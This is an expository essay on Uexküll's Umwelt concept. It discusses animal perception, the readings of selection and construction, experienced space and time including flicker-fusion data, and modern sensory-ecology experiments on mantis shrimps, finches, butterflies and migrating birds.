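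Uexküll introduced the toad with the words "the following has been said" and gave no numbers. It is also unclear what changed in the toad. The worm may have made it better at noticing long thin things, as a search image should. Or the toad may notice them just as well as before but be less selective about which ones it accepts.

Researchers who study how birds hunt camouflaged insects face the same ambiguity, because a bird that takes more of one kind of prey may see it more easily, like it better or meet it more often. To isolate the search image, an experimenter would keep hunger and the supply of prey constant and vary only which prey the animal has recently found. Some scenes should contain no prey, because otherwise an animal that has become quicker to attack anything would look like one that has become better at seeing prey.

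A search image needn't match anything present. Lorenz raised a starling in a room where it never saw a fly. One day the bird flew up, snapped at empty air, returned to its perch, pecked at its invisible catch and swallowed. Uexküll was certain that the starling's readiness to feed had produced an imaginary fly in its Umwelt without any stimulus.

Lorenz explained the same behaviour by the build-up of a hunting drive. A bird that hasn't hunted for a long time responds to weaker and weaker stimuli, and eventually goes through the motions of hunting without any stimulus. Brentari notes that Lorenz called this vacuum activity and was more careful than Uexküll about what the starling experienced. Lorenz remarked that the bird behaved like a person hallucinating, but left open whether it was.

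### Sign stimuli

Lorenz and the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen helped to found ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Ethologists call a single feature that sets off a whole response a sign stimulus. Uexküll had already described several such cases. When someone ties a chick by one foot, it peeps loudly, and the mother hen runs towards the sound with ruffled feathers even if she can't see the chick. When she sees it, she pecks furiously at an enemy that isn't there. If the tied chick is under a glass bell, where she can see it struggle but can't hear it, she ignores it.

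This experiment is more informative than most of Uexküll's examples because it tests sound and sight separately. The hen comes running when she hears a chick she can't see, but not when she sees a chick she can't hear, so the peeping must be what brings her. In the functional cycle, her pecking would normally drive an attacker away, which would stop the peeping and end the cycle.

The sight of another creature carrying something black triggered a jackdaw's attack on a cat with a jackdaw in its mouth. The attack looks like a deliberate rescue, but the bird also attacked when someone carried black swimming trunks past it, and it left alone a cat carrying a white jackdaw.

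Ethologists could adopt this method without accepting Uexküll's theory of perception. An experimenter presents an object's features separately and records which ones the animal responds to. This produces a list of effective features, whether or not the animal experiences them. Uexküll meant a perception mark to be more than an effective feature, because it was a property that the animal itself finds in the object.

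The difference also affected how Lorenz and Uexküll described imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to whatever it first follows. Brentari shows that Lorenz emphasised the strength of the bond, even when the bird was attached to a human. Uexküll treated the attachment as a confusion of perception images, in which the bird gives the meaning "mother" to the wrong thing.

### Selection or construction

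These examples are all relevant to whether an organism selects its Umwelt from the physical world or constructs it. Uexküll's writing supports both readings, often in the same book.

Several of Uexküll's remarks support the selective reading. He wrote of a "piece cut out" of the surroundings, said that each inhabitant's Umwelt cuts a certain piece out of the oak, and thought that even an astronomer with a telescope lives in a "tiny excerpt from Nature". Other remarks support the constructive reading. The 1934 book also states that every subject lives in a world of "only subjective realities", and that the objective realities of the surroundings never appear in an Umwelt as such. In 1940 he called the sky "a product of the eye".

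Feiten attributes the inconsistency to Uexküll's two kinds of work. Selection was enough for his scientific study of behaviour, but he needed construction when, as a philosopher of nature, he wanted to treat animals as subjects. He moved from one to the other without telling his readers. Feiten prefers the constructive reading because a physical description of the world contains no experience, and selecting parts of it won't add any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is among the later writers who chose the selective sense, and he applied "Umwelt" to organisms without reference to consciousness.

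Brentari has a different objection to the selective reading. He argues that a subject must have direct access to reality to select from it, and that on Kant's view nobody has such access. But selection doesn't seem to require it. A sieve selects small stones from large ones without having access to anything, and a receptor that responds to one chemical and ignores another could be selective in the same sense. Brentari's point does apply to an observer who says that an animal's Umwelt is a part of the world, because the observer has to explain where the description of the whole world comes from.

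Uexküll thought that an animal's Umwelt is selected from the human Umwelt. This fits the earthworm in the meadow, whose Umwelt lacks colours that we can see, but Corris notes that honeybees use ultraviolet light, which we can't see. A bee's Umwelt therefore can't be just a part of what a human observer sees. To keep the idea that an Umwelt is a selection, we have to say that animals select from the world as physics describes it. Most biologists would readily accept this, but Uexküll thought that physics, too, describes only a human Umwelt.

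Most of his examples don't decide between the readings. A supporter of selection can say that the hermit crab's sensitivities change with its needs, and that the hen is sensitive to peeping but not to struggling. The starling is the best case for construction, because there was no fly in the room to select, but it supports construction only if the bird experienced a fly. If Lorenz was right that a drive can set off the movements of hunting without any object, then nothing may have appeared to the starling, and an observer would record the same behavior either way.

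### Species or individual

Biologists usually speak of the Umwelt of a species, such as the bee or the tick. Feiten finds this partly reasonable, since all bees have similar sense organs and their experience probably has a similar structure. But he argues that only individuals have experience, so on the constructive reading each animal must have its own Umwelt. His later essay on the concept accordingly describes each of Uexküll's living beings as inhabiting "their own unique phenomenal world".

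Brentari treats the Umwelt as specific to a species, with human beings as an exception. A squirrel finds a climbing tone in the oak and a fox finds a protection tone, but the same oak also means completely different things to the forester and the girl, who belong to one species. Brentari finds such variety rare in other animals and criticises Uexküll for treating a difference between two people like the difference between a squirrel and a fox. He connects this with Uexküll's neglect of language, through which human beings can give a tree meanings that have little to do with their senses.

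Language surely increases the variety, but Uexküll's animals vary more than Brentari allows. The two toads had the same eyes but different search images, because one had eaten a worm and the other a spider. Dogs learn to use particular pieces of furniture. Any animal that knows its way around will rely on landmarks that mean nothing to a newcomer of the same species. The tone of an anemone can even change for a single hermit crab, in the time it takes the crab to get hungry.

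The two usages therefore suit different parts of the concept. Members of a species have largely the same sense organs, so they can detect largely the same stimuli, although this range can change with age. The tone of things depends much more on an animal's history and present needs. A zoologist who has tested the hearing of a few healthy jackdaws can reasonably generalize about the hearing of jackdaws, but the tests would not help determine what a particular person or object means to one of them.

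Lorenz's tame jackdaw Tschock, for example, followed him as if he were its mother, and later performed the courtship dance in front of the maid. It joined passing crows when it wanted company on a long flight, and when it found a young jackdaw, it adopted and fed it. No one could have predicted from a jackdaw's eyes and ears that it would court the maid.

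## Space and time in different Umwelten

Uexküll held that each subject's body produces its own space and time, and he called the belief in one space and one time for all living beings an illusion. In his view, the forester, the fox and the bark beetle find different things in the oak and also meet it in different spaces and times.

### Kant's forms and Felix Gross

Kant thought space and time were among the forms that the mind gives to experience, partly because a person can imagine an empty room but can't imagine the absence of space. Uexküll agreed that space and time come before any experience of objects, but he looked for their source in the body. In *The Kantian background of Uexküll’s notions of time and space*, Müller (2026) connects this step with Felix Gross, a little-known Viennese biologist who published a critique of Kant's theory in 1910.

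Gross thought Kant had shown that we need time before we can perceive events in it, but had not shown, as he claimed, that time itself has no sensory origin. In Gross's view, Kant missed this possibility because he considered only the five traditional senses. Gross added "vital sensations", such as warmth, cold and the feeling of one's own movement. Our muscles are always active, so they supply constant sensations of space, which become the background to colours, sounds and smells. He derived time in a similar way, from our awareness of the mind's constant activity in joining sensations together. Space and time still come first on this account, but they are not "pure" forms, because they start as sensations.

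Gross's argument is weakest where he infers from the constancy of muscle sensations that they form a background for the others. A refrigerator's hum can also be constant, but nobody hears other sounds as arranged inside it. Gross needed a further reason why muscle sensations should order all the others.

The evidence that Uexküll took the idea from Gross is circumstantial but fairly strong. Müller finds no attempt to derive space and time from the body in Uexküll's 1902 paper on animal psychology, although it discusses Kant, and no explicit link to Kant in the 1909 book. In 1913 Uexküll and Gross published a joint study of the crayfish claw, and Gross wrote the introduction to Uexküll's essay collection. Uexküll later credited Gross with showing how time depends on apperception, the activity by which the mind combines its sensations into one experience. They disagreed about the details. Gross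 derived space only from movements of whole parts of the body, while Uexküll also gave the nerve endings and the inner ear a role. Gross thought that space and time are continuous, but Uexküll built both out of smallest units.

### The spaces of action, touch and sight

The smallest unit of space is a place. Uexküll explained it by a local sign, a perception sign that gives a sensation its position. Müller compares local signs to the squares of an empty grid, which become places when colours or touches fill them. According to Uexküll, humans live in three spaces at once, which partly contradict each other.

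Effect space is the space of our own movements, which we know even with our eyes closed. Its unit is a step in one of six directions: left, right, up, down, forward or backward. The smallest step a person can make with the index finger of an outstretched arm is about two centimetres, and people who try to bring their fingertips together with their eyes closed can miss by that much.

Relying on the physiologist Elias von Cyon, Uexküll traced the three dimensions of space to the semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops in the vertebrate inner ear. Gross objected that the canals can help us find our way only if we already have some representation of space. Flies are also a problem for Uexküll's account, since they have no semicircular canals but still steer very well in three dimensions. He could answer that flies have a different kind of space, but he couldn't determine what kind from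 their flight paths.

Uexküll used an experiment by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber to illustrate tactile space. An experimenter touches the nape of someone's neck with the two points of a compass, a little over a centimetre apart, and the person feels two points. As the experimenter moves the compass down the back without changing the gap, the points seem to draw together until the person feels only one. Areas of skin that produce a single local sign are small on the fingertips, smaller on the tip of the tongue, and much larger on the back.

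In visual space, each light-sensitive element of the eye has its own local sign. Each element takes in a wider stretch of the world at greater distances, so a receding object covers fewer and fewer places until it vanishes into one. Because an insect's eye has far fewer elements than a human eye, Uexküll inferred that a fly lives in a coarser mosaic, without the details of things. A tick has only light-sensitive skin, and he thought that the places it sees and the places it touches are probably the same.

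Sight and touch can conflict. When a person lifts a cup to drink, it grows in visual space but stays the same size to the hand. The person doesn't notice the growth because touch overrides sight. Visual space also changes with age. Uexküll told of a small boy who saw workmen high on a church and asked his mother to reach up and get him the little dolls. The boy's "farthest plane", beyond which nothing looks farther away, was still close to him, so the church looked small and near.

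Uexküll called the mosaic of places a gift from the subject to the things around it. The results of Weber's test can be explained without so strong a claim. They show that skin on the back resolves less detail than skin on the neck, which is compatible with the selective reading. The test even relies on the distance between the points staying the same as they move down from the neck. Uexküll would have said that this distance belongs to the experimenter's visual space. That reply is consistent, but the experiment provides no reason to believe it.

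### Moments

Uexküll explained time in the same way. A moment sign is the smallest unit of time a subject can experience, and it becomes a moment when a sensation fills it. Nothing changes within a moment. He compared experienced time to a film, in which a series of still frames makes up a movement. Events seem slow to a subject with more moments in a given stretch of time, as in slow motion, and fast to one with fewer, as in a time-lapse film of a growing plant.

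Uexküll's colleague Gerhard Brecher measured the human moment at the Hamburg institute. He found that it lasts 1/18 of a second for sight, hearing and touch (Magnus 2011, *Time-plans of the organisms*). Because the three senses have different receptors, he concluded that the moment is a property of the nervous system as a whole.

To measure a snail's moment, an experimenter fixed the animal on a rubber ball so that it could crawl without getting anywhere, and tapped it with a stick. The snail recoiled at three taps a second but tried to climb onto the stick at four or more. Uexküll concluded that the snail has about four moments a second. Four evenly spaced taps can fill all of these moments, so the snail perceives the stick as solid, while three taps leave at least one moment empty, so the stick seems to come and go.

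The change in behaviour could have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve moments. If each touch leaves some excitation in the snail's nerves that takes a while to fade, faster tapping will raise the total, and the snail may start climbing when the total crosses a threshold. An experimenter could test this by varying the force of the taps, because harder taps should then make the snail climb at a slower tapping rate.

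Experiments on Siamese fighting fish suggested a much shorter moment. Uexküll reported that a fighting fish doesn't recognise its own reflection when it appears 18 times a second, but does when it appears at least 30 times a second. In another experiment, fish learned to take food in front of a grey disc and to avoid food in front of a slowly turning disc with black and white sectors, where they got a mild electric shock. As the second disc sped up, the fish became unsure. Once the black sectors followed each other within 1/50 of a second, the fish treated it as the grey one. Uexküll concluded that these fish, which hunt fast prey, see all movement slowed down. But the two tests suggest different moments, about 1/30 and 1/50 of a second, which is hard to explain if a moment is a fixed property of the animal.

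Uexküll also had a rule for how fast a motion looks, which is the number of places an object crosses in each moment:

apparent speed = places crossed ÷ moments elapsed

Suppose an object crosses 36 distinguishable places in a second. For a person with 18 moments a second, it crosses 36 ÷ 18 = 2 places per moment. For a subject with the same eyes but only 4 moments a second, it crosses 36 ÷ 4 = 9, so the motion looks 4.5 times as fast.

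This comparison assumes that both subjects have the same eyes. If the second subject's mosaic were so coarse that the same path covered only 8 places, the object would cross 8 ÷ 4 = 2 places per moment and look no faster than it does to the person. Uexküll also applied the rule in the other direction. If we gained thousands of extra receptors and kept our moments as they are, a snail would seem to move as fast as a horse. So the tapping experiment alone can't show how fast things seem to move to a snail, even if its result is right.

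Uexküll thought that action, like perception, has its own smallest unit of time, the *Nu*, set by the shortest possible muscle movement, such as a blink. He admitted that nobody had measured it.

### Flicker fusion across species

Biologists now use a related measure, the critical flicker fusion frequency. It is the lowest rate, in flashes per second (Hz), at which a flashing light looks steady. They find it by training animals to tell a flickering light from a steady one, or by recording the retina's electrical response to the flashes. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected values for 34 vertebrate species, including these:

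| Animal | Flicker fusion (Hz) | Body mass | Usual light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 216 g | Bright |
| Pigeon | 100 | 315 g | Bright |
| Dog | 80 | 13.9 kg | Bright |
| Human | 60 | 67 kg | Bright |
| American red squirrel | 60 | 215 g | Bright |
| Cat | 55 | 3.1 kg | Dim |
| Great horned owl | 45 | 1.5 kg | Dim |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 354 kg | Bright |
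| European eel | 14 | 71 g | Dim |

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have the highest values. Fast vision uses energy, and a heavy animal that turns slowly can make little use of it. Their best statistical model supports this and accounts for 79% of the variation. With the other factors held constant, a tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram is associated with a value about 13 Hz higher, and an extra 10 kg of body mass with one about 2 Hz lower. Animals that live in dim light have values 41 Hz lower, since their eyes must collect light for longer.

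The effect of mass in this model therefore comes mostly from very heavy animals. Ten kilograms hardly change the predicted value, but the leatherback's 354 kg lower it by about 71 Hz. The model can be badly wrong for small animals. The two squirrels in the table weigh the same and are both active by day. The red squirrel's metabolic rate is more than twice the ground squirrel's, yet its value is only half as high.

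Small songbirds also depart from the trend. A model based on Healy and colleagues' work predicted 95 to 97 Hz for blue tits and two species of flycatcher. In the behavioural tests of *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), the birds detected flicker at up to 145 Hz. These birds catch insects or manoeuvre through branches, so their way of life may affect the speed of their vision more than their weight does.

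Later comparisons show a similar pattern. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* describes a 2026 study of species from across the animal kingdom, in which flying animals had values about twice as high as non-flying ones. Animals that chase their prey also had high values, and some insects and birds exceeded 200 Hz. Lead author Clinton Haarlem links the differences to how animals move and hunt, according to University of Galway's *Fast paced lives demand faster vision*.

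The systematic review *A flashing light may not be that flashy* gives a range from 0.57 Hz in a giant African snail to between 300 and 500 Hz in the beetle *Melanophila acuminata*. The beetle's figure comes from its pit organ, which detects heat radiation, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it was inaccurate. The snail's figure is about a seventh of the four taps a second that Uexküll's snail needed. The species may differ, but such a large gap between sight and touch makes it doubtful that snails have one moment for all their senses.

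The human figures are also inconsistent, because smooth motion and steady light have different thresholds and Uexküll's theory allows for only one. If our moment lasts 1/18 of a second, a light that flashes 40 times a second should look steady, since every moment contains at least two flashes. Yet people can see it flicker in bright conditions. Similarly, a film shown at eighteen frames a second can give a fair impression of smooth movement, but the screen flickers unless the projector shows each frame more than once.

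### How long a second feels

The Trinity announcement says that animals with high flicker fusion are "effectively experiencing a slower-moving world". This is Uexküll's film comparison again, and it leaves out half of how slow motion works. A camera operator records many frames a second, and then a projector shows them at a lower rate. If the projector ran at the camera's rate, the film would look sharper but last exactly as long as the event. A pigeon's eye may well take in more changes per second than ours. Nothing in the measurement shows that the pigeon "plays them back" more slowly, and the comparison works only if every moment feels equally long to every animal. (Uexküll had the further difficulty of counting moments per second while denying that there is any objective time to count them against.)

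Flicker fusion frequency may be a poor measure of how an animal experiences time. Many of the values come from recordings of the retina, which can respond separately to flashes that the rest of the nervous system merges. Flicker fusion frequency also rises with the brightness of the light, but nobody supposes that a minute feels longer in brighter light.

Critical flicker fusion may still be relevant to experience. Healy and colleagues cite evidence that temporal resolution and the felt passage of time are linked in people who track fast-moving stimuli. Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020) tentatively estimates a chance of about 40% that flicker fusion roughly tracks subjective time under ideal conditions. I think that estimate justifies further study but is a poor basis for saying that a second lasts longer for a starling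 than for a cat.

In 2026, Ishan Singhal, Anil Seth and Jonathan Birch proposed describing an animal's "timescape" by several features instead of a single speed (LSE, *New paper explores how animals experience time*, 2026). The Debrief's *Scientists Say 'Timescapes' Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time* lists five: how an animal combines the parts of one moment, how new input revises what it perceives, how long its attention stays on one thing, how long a perception outlasts its stimulus, and how long perception takes to switch. A species can be quick in one of these and slow in another, so "faster" and "slower" may not describe its experience of time at all.

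Researchers still dispute whether perception comes in separate moments, as Gross and Uexküll did. Flicker fusion is consistent with both views, because a continuous process with a limited speed of response also blurs rapid flashes together. A mercury thermometer, for example, responds continuously but still smooths out quick changes in temperature.

Supporters of discrete moments point to an illusion in which a spinning wheel, seen in continuous light, sometimes appears to turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Critics reply that two such wheels side by side often reverse at different times, which wouldn't be expected if perception were a single series of snapshots. Others take the intermediate view that the brain processes stimuli more or less continuously but conscious perception changes in steps.

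Temporal illusions in humans typically involve intervals of 100 to 450 milliseconds, far longer than Brecher's moment of about 56 milliseconds. If a later stimulus can change how an earlier one appears that long afterward, one moment isn't finished when the next begins, and Uexküll's strip of film is the wrong model even for the human Umwelt.

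## How the perceptual worlds of animals are measured

Uexküll inferred most Umwelten from the anatomy of an animal's sense organs and from watching what it did. Researchers in sensory ecology, the study of how animals use their senses in the places where they live, have since collected much better evidence that species perceive different worlds. Their evidence bears on four separate questions:

- What do the animal's receptors respond to?
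- How much of that response does the nervous system keep?
- Which differences can the animal act on in a behavioural test?
- Which of those differences does it use in the wild?

Popular accounts often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all four. For example, they may take many kinds of colour receptor as evidence that an animal sees colours we can't imagine, even though its nervous system may discard much of what the receptors pick up.

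### Twelve receptors and coarse colour vision

An animal that picks out a blue card may be responding only to its brightness. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch ruled this out in honeybees by training them to find sugar water on a blue card and then placing the card among greys of many shades. A bee that saw only brightness would confuse the card with one of the greys. His bees found the blue card, so they must have seen its colour.

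Researchers have used versions of this test on mantis shrimps, crustaceans with up to twelve classes of colour receptor. Most animals have two to four. If more classes of receptor meant finer colour vision, mantis shrimps should be able to distinguish colours that look identical to us.

In 2014, Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested how far apart two wavelengths had to be for mantis shrimp to distinguish them. They first trained four to seven animals of a small species, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, on each of ten colours, according to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod crustaceans* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gives the result as 15 to 25 nanometres (nm), depending on the part of the spectrum. Honeybees need 5 to 20 nm and humans 1 to 8 nm, though each has only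 three types of colour receptor.

In most colour vision, neurons compare the responses of receptors with overlapping ranges. A small change in wavelength strengthens the response of one receptor type and weakens that of its neighbour, so the comparison reveals the shift. Thoen and colleagues suggested that mantis shrimps skip this comparison and register only which receptors respond most strongly, in which case two wavelengths within one receptor's band would look alike.

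Wang and Marshall tested the suggestion by covering the animals' tanks with coloured tents. Each animal had learned to take a coloured cable tie from a holder and leave two grey ones. Under a green tent, green and grey ties both reflect mainly green light, so an animal that did not compare signals from different receptors should confuse them. But animals trained on green chose correctly in 76% of 107 trials under green light, and those trained on red did so in 74% of 99 trials under red light, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimps compare signals from some receptors and also sort colours into broad bands.

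Animals trained on blue got 40% right under blue light, which is statistically no better than guessing, but this is based on 20 trials with four animals. Only 20 of the 69 animals in the experiment performed reliably enough in daylight to be included, so the figures describe the best learners.

The count of twelve understates how complicated the receptors are. In *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026) produced 17 visual pigments of a Caribbean species outside the animal and measured which wavelengths each one responds to. Most responded best to green light, but three peaked at 592, 607 and 615 nm, unusually far into the red. In the eye, several pigments and coloured filters together determine what a row of receptors can detect. These measurements are precise, but they can't show how many colours the animal tells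 apart.

### Colour categories in finches

Male zebra finches' beaks range from light orange to dark red, and females prefer the red ones. In *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, Caves, Green and colleagues (2018) tested whether females perceive this range as continuous, using eight coloured papers that spanned it. The steps between neighbouring colours were about equal, based on the sensitivity of the finches' receptors.

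The experimenters covered six wells in a board with paper discs. Four discs were a single colour, and two had halves of different colours. The birds had learned that seeds lay only under the two-coloured discs. A bird passed a trial if it flipped both of these before any other, which would happen by chance once in 15 trials. A bird that couldn't distinguish the two halves would have to guess, because all six discs would look much alike.

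The 26 females were much better at telling colour 1 from colour 6 than from colour 5, and at telling colour 8 from colour 5 than from colour 6. Both results pointed to a boundary between 5 and 6. Caves and colleagues then tested pairs two steps apart along the whole range. The birds passed 26 percentage points more often when a pair straddled the boundary, although the steps were about equal for their receptors.

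The coloured papers also differed in brightness, as real beaks do, and tests with greys suggested that brightness explains only part of the effect. Stronger evidence comes from Bengalese finches, which are black, brown and white, with no orange or red markings. Caves, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of categorical color perception in two Estrildid finches*, gave ten females the same task and found no boundary. The birds' success depended on how much two colours differed in hue and brightness, wherever they lay in the range.

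To check whether ten birds were enough to reveal a boundary, the researchers took a thousand random samples of ten zebra finches from the original 26. The step from 5 to 6 had the largest effect in all but six of the samples.

Nobody has measured the Bengalese finch's receptors, but receptors vary little within this family of birds. The difference between the two species therefore probably arises in how their nervous systems process the signals. If so, a list of an animal's receptors and their exact sensitivities is not enough to describe its perception world.

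The boundary may have evolved to help females judge beaks, but the evidence for this is weak. Zebra finches also divide blue-green colours into categories, though these colours have no known use as signals in the species. The experiments didn't test whether females choose mates according to the boundary.

### Human biases and the sharpness of sight

Biologists have become good at looking for senses that humans lack, but Caves, Nowicki and Johnsen (2019) argue in *Von Uexküll Revisited* that biologists are worse at noticing when an animal perceives less than humans do, and attribute this to three biases. Researchers assume without testing that an animal perceives a stimulus the way they perceive or measure it. They give too much weight to whatever looks complex or striking to them. They also assume that animals divide up the sensory world as scientists do. The finches show that this last assumption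 can be wrong, since one species perceived evenly spaced colours as two groups and the other did not.

How striking the patterns on butterfly wings look to butterflies depends on their visual acuity, the ability to see fine detail. People find the patterns striking and easily assume that butterflies do too, which shows how the other two biases can mislead. Biologists measure acuity in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white stripes that an animal can distinguish within one degree of its field of view. *Details That Look Sharp to People May be Blurry to Their Pets* (Duke Today, 2018) describes a comparison of about 600 species. Humans reach about 60 cycles per degree and the wedge-tailed eagle 140, but most insects can't distinguish more than one.

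Wright, Manel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying visual acuity in Heliconius butterflies*, placed butterflies one at a time inside a rotating drum with striped walls. A butterfly that can see the stripes turns its head to follow them, so the researchers used finer and finer stripes until it stopped. The average was 0.49 cycles per degree. The geometry of the drum also gives the narrowest pair of stripes that an animal can see at any distance:

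width of stripe pair = (2π × distance ÷ 360) ÷ acuity

At one metre, one degree covers about 17.5 mm. The average butterfly therefore needs a stripe pair at least 17.5 ÷ 0.49 = 36 mm wide. Turning the formula around gives the distance at which a particular pattern blurs, here one with stripe pairs 5 mm wide:

| Viewer | Acuity (cycles per degree) | Narrowest stripe pair visible at 1 m | Distance at which 5 mm pairs blur |
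| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 0.09 | 194 mm | 2.6 cm |
| *Heliconius* butterfly, average | 0.49 | 36 mm | 14 cm |
| *Heliconius* males with the sharpest sight | 1.4 | 12 mm | 40 cm |
| Small insect-eating bird | 22 | 0.8 mm | 6.3 m |
| Human | 60 | 0.3 mm | 17 m |

So a bird could see this pattern from several metres away, while another butterfly at arm's length would see at most its overall colours. The bird's acuity is an average of two insect-eating species, because nobody knows the acuity of the birds that hunt *Heliconius*. The figures also assume strong contrast, and fainter patterns would blur at shorter distances.

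Butterflies may still use wing patterns. Many experiments have shown that *Heliconius* males distinguish females whose wings look different. They may do this from close up, or mainly by colour, which can remain visible after the pattern has blurred. Acuity limits the distance at which an animal can see a pattern, but only its behaviour can show whether it uses the pattern within that distance.

Acuity can also help decide between explanations of a signal. Some spiders decorate their webs with white zigzags, which might lure insects or might warn birds not to fly into the web. Duke Today reports that birds can see the zigzags from up to six feet away, whereas house flies can barely see them. This supports the warning explanation, although a fly might still be drawn to a pale blur.

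The researchers who compared the 600 species also made pictures of such scenes by removing detail from photographs. They caution that the pictures don't show what the animals see, because the brain can, for instance, sharpen edges. Wright and colleagues point out, however, that the brain can't add information the eye never took in.

Receptors limit colour vision in the same way. *Trichromacy is insufficient for mate detection in a mimetic butterfly* (2025) predicts, based on the receptors of *Adelpha fessonia*, that this butterfly may be unable to distinguish its own orange patches from those of a similar species. No behavioural experiment has yet tested this.

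### Tests that suit the animal

When an animal fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not suit it. Bueno-Guerra (2018), in *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt in the Evolutionary Study of Cognition*, uses the two halves of the Umwelt to guide experimenters. For the perception world, they should find out which sense the species mainly relies on, present the task to that sense, and control for cues that the animal can detect but they can't. For the effect world, they should ask for an action the animal already performs. Tortoises, for example, can choose a picture by pressing a touchscreen with their noses, and honeybees can choose by flying into one of two tunnels.

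Bueno-Guerra adds a social world (Sozialwelt), the way members of a species normally deal with one another. Chimpanzees gave inconsistent results in experiments where they could solve a task by helping each other. In 2001 Brian Hare and colleagues had them compete for food instead. Lower-ranking chimpanzees went more often for food that their dominant rival hadn't seen being hidden, so they were taking account of what the rival had seen. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from the tests' cooperative design.

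Bueno-Guerra and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between a person who had hit someone and a person who had stopped the fight and comforted the victim. Young males consistently chose the hitter. The researchers suggested afterwards that the young males may have seen him as a strong ally. That may be right, but with some ingenuity one can explain away almost any unwelcome result by supposing that the animals saw the situation differently. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted something new, for instance that young males lose interest in a hitter who is then beaten.

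An animal's living conditions can also cause it to fail a test. In an early experiment, peacock mantis shrimps couldn't tell a pale blue food container from grey ones, which researchers took as a clue to how their colour vision works. Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, used the same blue with *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, and these animals learned to pick it out. The two species may differ. But the animals in the 2022 study also got worse at telling colours from grey during months under artificial light, so the lighting may partly explain how an animal performs.

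Screens cause similar problems. Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues (2024), in *Through an animal's eye*, point out that a standard monitor refreshes 60 times a second, which looks steady to humans but flickering to a honeybee. They also describe zebrafish that reliably showed fear of a robotic copy of a predator but not of a computer animation. An experimenter who had used only the animation might have concluded that zebrafish don't recognise the predator by sight.

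A flawed test can also make an animal look more capable than it is. In many experiments, bees learn to choose between pictures, getting sugar water for a correct choice and bitter quinine solution for a wrong one. Both liquids look like plain water to us, but quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see. A bee might avoid the quinine by its colour without learning anything about the pictures.

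Brebner and colleagues found 22 recent papers that used quinine in this way, and none mentioned the problem. In control experiments bees didn't learn to avoid the drops by sight, but the background there may have hidden the colour. The 22 results could well be sound, but only two of the papers gave enough detail about the lighting and the background to judge whether the drops were visible.

### What migrating birds use

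Even a well-designed laboratory test may not show what an animal does outside. Brebner and colleagues mention Australian native bees that preferred native flowers in the field but chose non-native ones in the laboratory.

Experiments with captive migratory birds have shown that they can find compass directions from the Sun, the stars, polarised light and the Earth's magnetic field. Much less is known about which of these a wild bird relies on at a given moment, or what makes it switch. It might use one cue at a time, or combine them all, giving each more or less weight as conditions change.

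Demšar, Zein and Long (2025), in *A new data-driven paradigm for the study of avian migratory navigation*, propose reconstructing a bird's "navigational Umwelt". GPS tracks would represent the effect world, since they record where the bird flew, how fast and where it turned. The perception world would come from records of conditions along the route, such as wind, landmarks, the magnetic field, gases in the air and infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Software would then search the combined data for points where a change in conditions coincides with a change in flight.

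Much of the data already exists. The online archive Movebank holds more than 6.3 billion animal locations from over 1,400 species. Researchers mostly lack tools for matching these tracks to less common environmental records. For example, a satellite measures the total amount of a gas between the ground and the top of the atmosphere, and researchers have to estimate from this how much was near the ground. Demšar and colleagues have built a tool for the magnetic field and used it to find that greater white-fronted geese flew faster and turned through a wider range of angles during magnetic storms.

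In Uexküll's terms, most of these records describe a bird's surroundings, and they describe its Umwelt only where the bird can sense what the instruments measured. Wind is especially hard to interpret because it can push a bird off course whether or not the bird notices it. Conditions also change together, so a bird that turns when clouds cover the stars may be responding to the wind that brought the clouds. Demšar and colleagues present the patterns they hope to find as hypotheses, and testing them would still require experiments that change one cue and keep the others constant.

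### What the measurements leave out

The mantis shrimps and finches in these experiments were working for food. In Uexküll's terms, the coloured objects had a feeding tone, and the results may not hold when the same colours mean something else. In National Geographic's *The mantis shrimp sees like a satellite* (2014), Thomas Cronin, who studies mantis shrimp vision, wonders whether the animals combine their receptor signals differently for different tasks and need finer colour discrimination to judge a mate's display than to recognise food. If so, a mantis shrimp's Umwelt might contain more colours during courtship than while feeding.

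Behavioural tests also don't directly measure how a colour looks to the animal. Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, asked whether biologists could draw Uexküll's perceptual worlds as maps, on which the distance between two colours or smells would predict how similar they are to the animal. The finch experiments provide data for such a map, on which colours 5 and 6 would be unusually far apart for zebra finches. But two animals could have identical maps even if every colour looked different to one than to the other, as long as the similarities and differences between colours were the same for both.

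## The Umwelt in ecology and conservation

Uexküll never saw himself as an ecologist, as Schnödl and Sprenger point out, although some writers credit him with founding ecology. Feiten quotes a description of him as the "founder of two separate disciplines, ecology and semiotics". Uexküll's questions differed from those of ecologists, who study where living things occur, how many there are, and how they affect one another and their physical surroundings. He started from a single animal and asked what it perceives and does. He could fully describe a tick's Umwelt, for example, without knowing how many ticks live in the wood.

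### What ecologists took from Uexküll

As the word "Umwelt" spread, Uexküll complained in 1912 that its actual meaning had been lost. He said people were using it for an organism's particular surroundings, just as they had used the French word "milieu". He disliked "milieu" because it suggested that outside conditions shape the organism. In a 1923 article that Schnödl and Sprenger quote, he wrote that nobody is the product of a milieu and that "everyone is master of his Umwelt".

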